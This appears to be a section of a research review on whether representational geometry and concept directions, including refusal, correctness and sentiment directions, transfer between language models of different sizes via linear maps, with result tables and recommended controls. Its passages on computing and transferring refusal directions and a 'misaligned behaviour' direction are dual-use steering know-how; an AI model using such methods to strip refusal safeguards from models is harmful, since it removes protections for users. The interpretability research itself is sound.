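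They propose that models converge on which points are neighbours but not on the distances between points, even close neighbours. The claim about close neighbours has weaker support because it rests on a version of CKA that counts only very close points, which showed no agreement after calibration. That measure gives almost any two sets of hidden states a raw score near 1, because it treats nearly every point as unrelated to every other. Shuffling can hardly lower that score, so the test could miss real agreement. When they widened the range of distances that counted, agreement was significant again.

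### Distances and neighbours in pairs of language models

Two language models should have more in common than a model that processes images and one that processes captions. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states for the same questions across 136 pairs of instruction-tuned language models, using questions from nine domains, including maths, programming, law and Spanish. The last column gives the share of variance within a domain that a linear map predicts on new questions, and covers 110 ordered pairs of 11 models.

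| Relative depth | Rank correlation of distances | Share of 10 nearest neighbours in common | CKA | Variance predicted linearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

After shuffling, the correlation of distances falls to zero and CKA to at most 0.03, so these models share a good deal of global geometry. The agreement looks more complete under CKA than under distance correlation. One likely reason is that CKA gives the most weight to large differences, such as the one between Spanish questions and programming questions, which any competent model separates. Distance correlations are also higher within a model family (0.71) than across families (0.53).

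Armstrong and colleagues don't break these similarity figures down by model size. The measurements that do compare sizes cover only particular sets of vectors. Lee and colleagues found similar angles between token vectors across most sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3 but not Gemma 2, and the emotion vectors of a 2B and a 27B model had nearly the same arrangement. There is therefore no good evidence that global agreement improves with size, or that it fails between small and large models.

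Procrustes can work when the two models' distances only partly agree. It uses known pairs of texts, so differences in distance distort the rotation but can't cause mismatches, and Murphy and Brostow's rotations worked despite imperfect agreement. GW has to infer the pairs from the distances, so the same differences can ruin the matching. In the colour experiments, GW succeeded when the distances had a correlation of 0.77 but failed in a case where it was 0.71. The language models' correlation at middle depth is 0.65. Correlations from such different data aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to expect GW to work on raw hidden states.

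GW accepts any table that compares items within a set, so one could replace the distances with a record of which points are neighbours. The evidence of growth with scale is strongest for this kind of shared structure. But two language models share only three or four of a text's ten nearest neighbours, and many neighbourhoods may be hard to tell apart without other information.

### How much a linear map can predict

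At middle depth, a linear map explained slightly less than half of the variance within a domain. A more flexible non-linear map explained only 5 to 7 percentage points more, so non-linearity isn't the main reason the linear map falls short. Limited sample size is part of the reason. The linear map explained 27% of the variance with 600 questions spread over all nine domains and 47% with 5,400, and more questions might raise this further.

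Maps predict poorly outside the domains they were fitted on. A map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variance there, but its average score on the other eight domains was −1.94, much worse than always predicting the domain's average state. This score overstates the problem for concept directions because it penalises errors in the average, which cancel when a map transfers a difference between two states. The result still suggests that a good fit on one kind of text doesn't extend to another.

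These figures also aren't broken down by model size. Chen and colleagues conclude from their affine maps that small and large models learn "highly similar representation spaces", but they mostly measured how well one space linearly predicts the other, which doesn't require distances within the two spaces to be similar. However well it predicts, the output of an affine map from a small model can't span more dimensions than that model has.

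### Whether both models have the concept

The remaining claim is the easiest to test, because one can compute the direction in each model and see whether it works. Armstrong and colleagues did this for 11 models. Their correctness direction is the average difference between a model's hidden state for a question with the right answer and its states for the same question with wrong answers. They used it to select the highest-scoring answer to each question in ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The first ARC column instead shows accuracy when the selected answer is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The sentiment probe is a difference of means, and chance accuracy is 50%.

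| Model | ARC, most probable answer | ARC, own direction | TruthfulQA, own direction | Sentiment, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 34% | 73% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 49% | 66% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 65% | 72% | 94% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 52% | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 78% | 71% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 69% | 74% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 69% | 78% | 90% |
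| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 85% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 89% | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 82% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 93% | 84% | 93% |

The effect of model size depends on the concept. Sentiment is about as clear in the 1B Llama as in the 70B one. Correctness on science questions is much clearer in the larger models and hardly exists as a usable direction in the two smallest, so a map from either of those would have little to transfer.

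A concept may also appear at different depths in different models. A direction that makes a model refuse requests worked at the halfway point of most of the models, but in Qwen2.5-72B it had no effect there at any strength and worked only at the three-quarter point.

### Transfer across 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues then transferred these directions between the models with ridge regression. The models range from 1B to 72B parameters, so many of the pairs combine a small model with a large one. They did not use the target model's labels to fit the maps or transfer the directions. For each direction except the sentiment probe, the table gives the transferred direction's effect as a percentage of the native direction's effect, so 100 means as good as native, and a negative number means worse than using no direction. For refusal, the effect is how often the model refuses harmless requests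 when the direction is added. The last column gives the accuracy of the transferred sentiment probe, compared with an average of 89.5% for native probes.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54 | 16 | 77 | 82% |
| The same, plus unlabelled texts of the concept's kind | 102 | 88 | 98 | 90% |
| The same, plus similar texts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 89% |
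| Primary-school maths questions only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 58% |
| Ordinary questions, with a random source direction | 0 | −149 | −3 | 48% |

The choice of text mattered far more than the choice of models. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions raised refusal from 54 to 102. The text also has to be specific. For example, the ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, so they contained no variation between right and wrong answers.

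Ridge regression explains why. It shrinks a source direction v wherever the fitting texts vary little. Armstrong and colleagues define coverage as the share of the direction's length that remains after this shrinkage:

c = ‖(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀXv‖ / ‖v‖

If the two models really are linearly related on the relevant texts, the angle θ between the expected transferred and native directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

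where κ is at least 1 and grows if the true map shrinks v more than other directions. In the best case, κ = 1, the average coverage of 0.88 for refusal under the ordinary questions allows an error of up to 28 degrees. With the extra texts, coverage rises to 0.995 and the limit falls to 6 degrees. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, and those below 0.8 only 4%. Coverage doesn't say which models suit each other, however. When the map used only ordinary questions, it had no correlation with how well refusal transferred in different pairs.

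This account also fits Chen and colleagues' failures with languages that are rare in the kind of web text they used for their maps. Steering Gemma 2 2B toward Czech worked on 42% of prompts with the model's own vector, but on only 2% with a vector transferred from the 9B model.

Model size made no difference to refusal transfer once the map had the extra texts. Transfer from the 1B Llama to the 70B one reached 101% of the native effect, and transfer in the other direction reached 96%. Larger source models did better on ARC, where every source with at least 2.6B parameters recovered 86% or more, while the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target. Those two models' own ARC directions barely worked or didn't work at all, so their poor transfers probably come from the missing concept rather than the difference in size.

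### Failures and weak results

A map can predict hidden states well without giving any control over the target model. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small neural networks to convert middle-layer states between models with 0.5B to 7B parameters. One test compared the converted state for a question with the target's own states for 20 questions and checked whether the closest match was the same question. The other replaced a hidden state in the target with the converted one, let the model write, and checked whether the text's hidden state was closest to the state for that same question. The control inserted the state for a different question.

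| Source and target | Correct match, of 20 questions | Text matches question | Text matches question, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → FLAN-T5 | 5% | – | – |

Chance is 5%. The first three pairs are all decoder-only models, which process text from left to right. Matching failed on FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. The best-matched pair had no effect on the generated text.

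The single positive result is fragile because it rests on 7 successes in 30 trials that reuse ten questions, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. Even in the successes, the model usually wrote something related to the question instead of answering it. For example, a state for "How many wheels does a standard bicycle have?" led to text about animals' legs. The failures also don't show that Mistral's architecture is the problem, because the models differ in size, depth and training too, and the experiment replaced a state at only one token.

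Agarwal (2026) tested steering vectors across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), transferred vectors had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases at the best strength for each pair, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of transferred vectors wasn't significant (p = 0.14). Performing close to native vectors is weak evidence of successful transfer here, because native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points. Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal found that transfer worsened below about 1.7B parameters, whereas their own two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102% of the effect of native refusal steering.

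Syed (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

### Why a successful transfer can mislead

Suppose a network represents images of handwritten digits with ten arbitrary vectors, one per digit, that carry no information about an image's shape. If these vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to a state that a second network classifies correctly. The combined network then makes no mistakes, although the two networks share only the division into ten classes. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) cites a paper on model stitching by Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) with this general danger as its title, *Functional alignment can mislead*.

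*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) traces part of the problem to the map's training objective. Training the map to minimise the combined network's task errors can make a layer appear more similar to some other layer than to itself. Such maps also produce hidden states unlike those the receiving network normally has, even when the two layers have the same architecture. Training the map to match the hidden states directly avoids this. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors that would not affect later layers, and proposes matching the later layers' states as well.

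Ridge regression and Procrustes both match hidden states directly, but the fitting texts can cause a similar problem, as they did for Huang and colleagues. Inserting the ridge solution for M into the transferred vector Mv gives

Mv = Yᵀw, where w = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹v

The transferred vector is therefore a weighted sum of the target model's states on the fitting texts, with weights that come from the source model. If those texts include examples of the concept, the source direction will tend to give them positive weights and the contrasting texts negative ones. The sum then resembles the target's own difference of means between the two groups, even if the two models represent everything else differently.

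The formula suggests that once the fit includes harmful and harmless requests, a result near 100% mainly requires that both models distinguish the two. Armstrong and colleagues go further and take their refusal result as evidence that the same mechanism exists in both models. However, a direction computed in the target from the same 16 requests of each kind achieved 97% of the native effect without any transfer. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence of wider shared structure, because nobody chose those questions to contain the contrast.

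Transfer can still be useful despite the formula, as it was for ARC, where the source model in effect labelled the texts for the target. The best direction that Armstrong and colleagues could find in the target without labels did worse than using no direction, while the transferred one recovered 88% of the native gain.

### Controls that make a result informative

Shuffling the pairs before fitting shows how much of a score comes from the flexibility of the map and the width of the models, because the score that remains after shuffling can't depend on matching the right texts. If the experiment also searches for the best layers, that search has to be repeated for every shuffle.

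Another check replaces a trained network with an untrained one, because similarity scores can be high even without training. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure what the map itself learns. In Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the untrained versions had a CKA of about 0.81 and the trained ones only 0.01. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. The sample may also have inflated the untrained score, since it had at most a few dozen words and the models have hundreds of coordinates. The shared-neighbour score was higher after training, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 before.

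Random directions of equal length test whether any push of that size would change the behaviour. It's best to include random source directions sent through the same map, because a map can turn even a random vector toward directions in which the target varies a lot. When Armstrong and colleagues added each kind to steer refusal, neither produced more than 1% of the native effect. A direction computed from shuffled labels is a stricter control. In Bonás and colleagues' 70B model, it raised the behaviour more than the transferred vector did, although random directions had almost no effect.

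Comparing a transferred direction with the target model's native direction helps distinguish a bad map from a target in which the concept barely works. Mistral-7B's own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless requests. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B as a target for that test because it refused only 9% of harmful requests without steering. When the native effect is small, percentages of it are unstable, and their weakest refusal results were mostly for the 1B Llama, where the native effect was among the smallest. The native direction should get the same tuning of strength and layer as the transferred one.

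A map between two models may transfer a concept's direction only because the texts used to fit the map contained examples with and without that concept. Testing on held-out concepts rules this out. The map has to be fitted on general text or on other concepts, with enough variety to cover the direction being tested. Removing the labels or using different examples of the same concept isn't enough, because the texts still contain the contrast.

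Finally, a comparison of directions' benefits should hold their side effects equal. Sadeghi and Becker did this by choosing steering strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally, so no direction could look better only because it was applied more strongly. This control doesn't rule out a direction that merely biases the model toward one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests for that bias by steering models on rules they already apply correctly, and finds that steering meant to repair faulty reasoning often favours one answer label everywhere.
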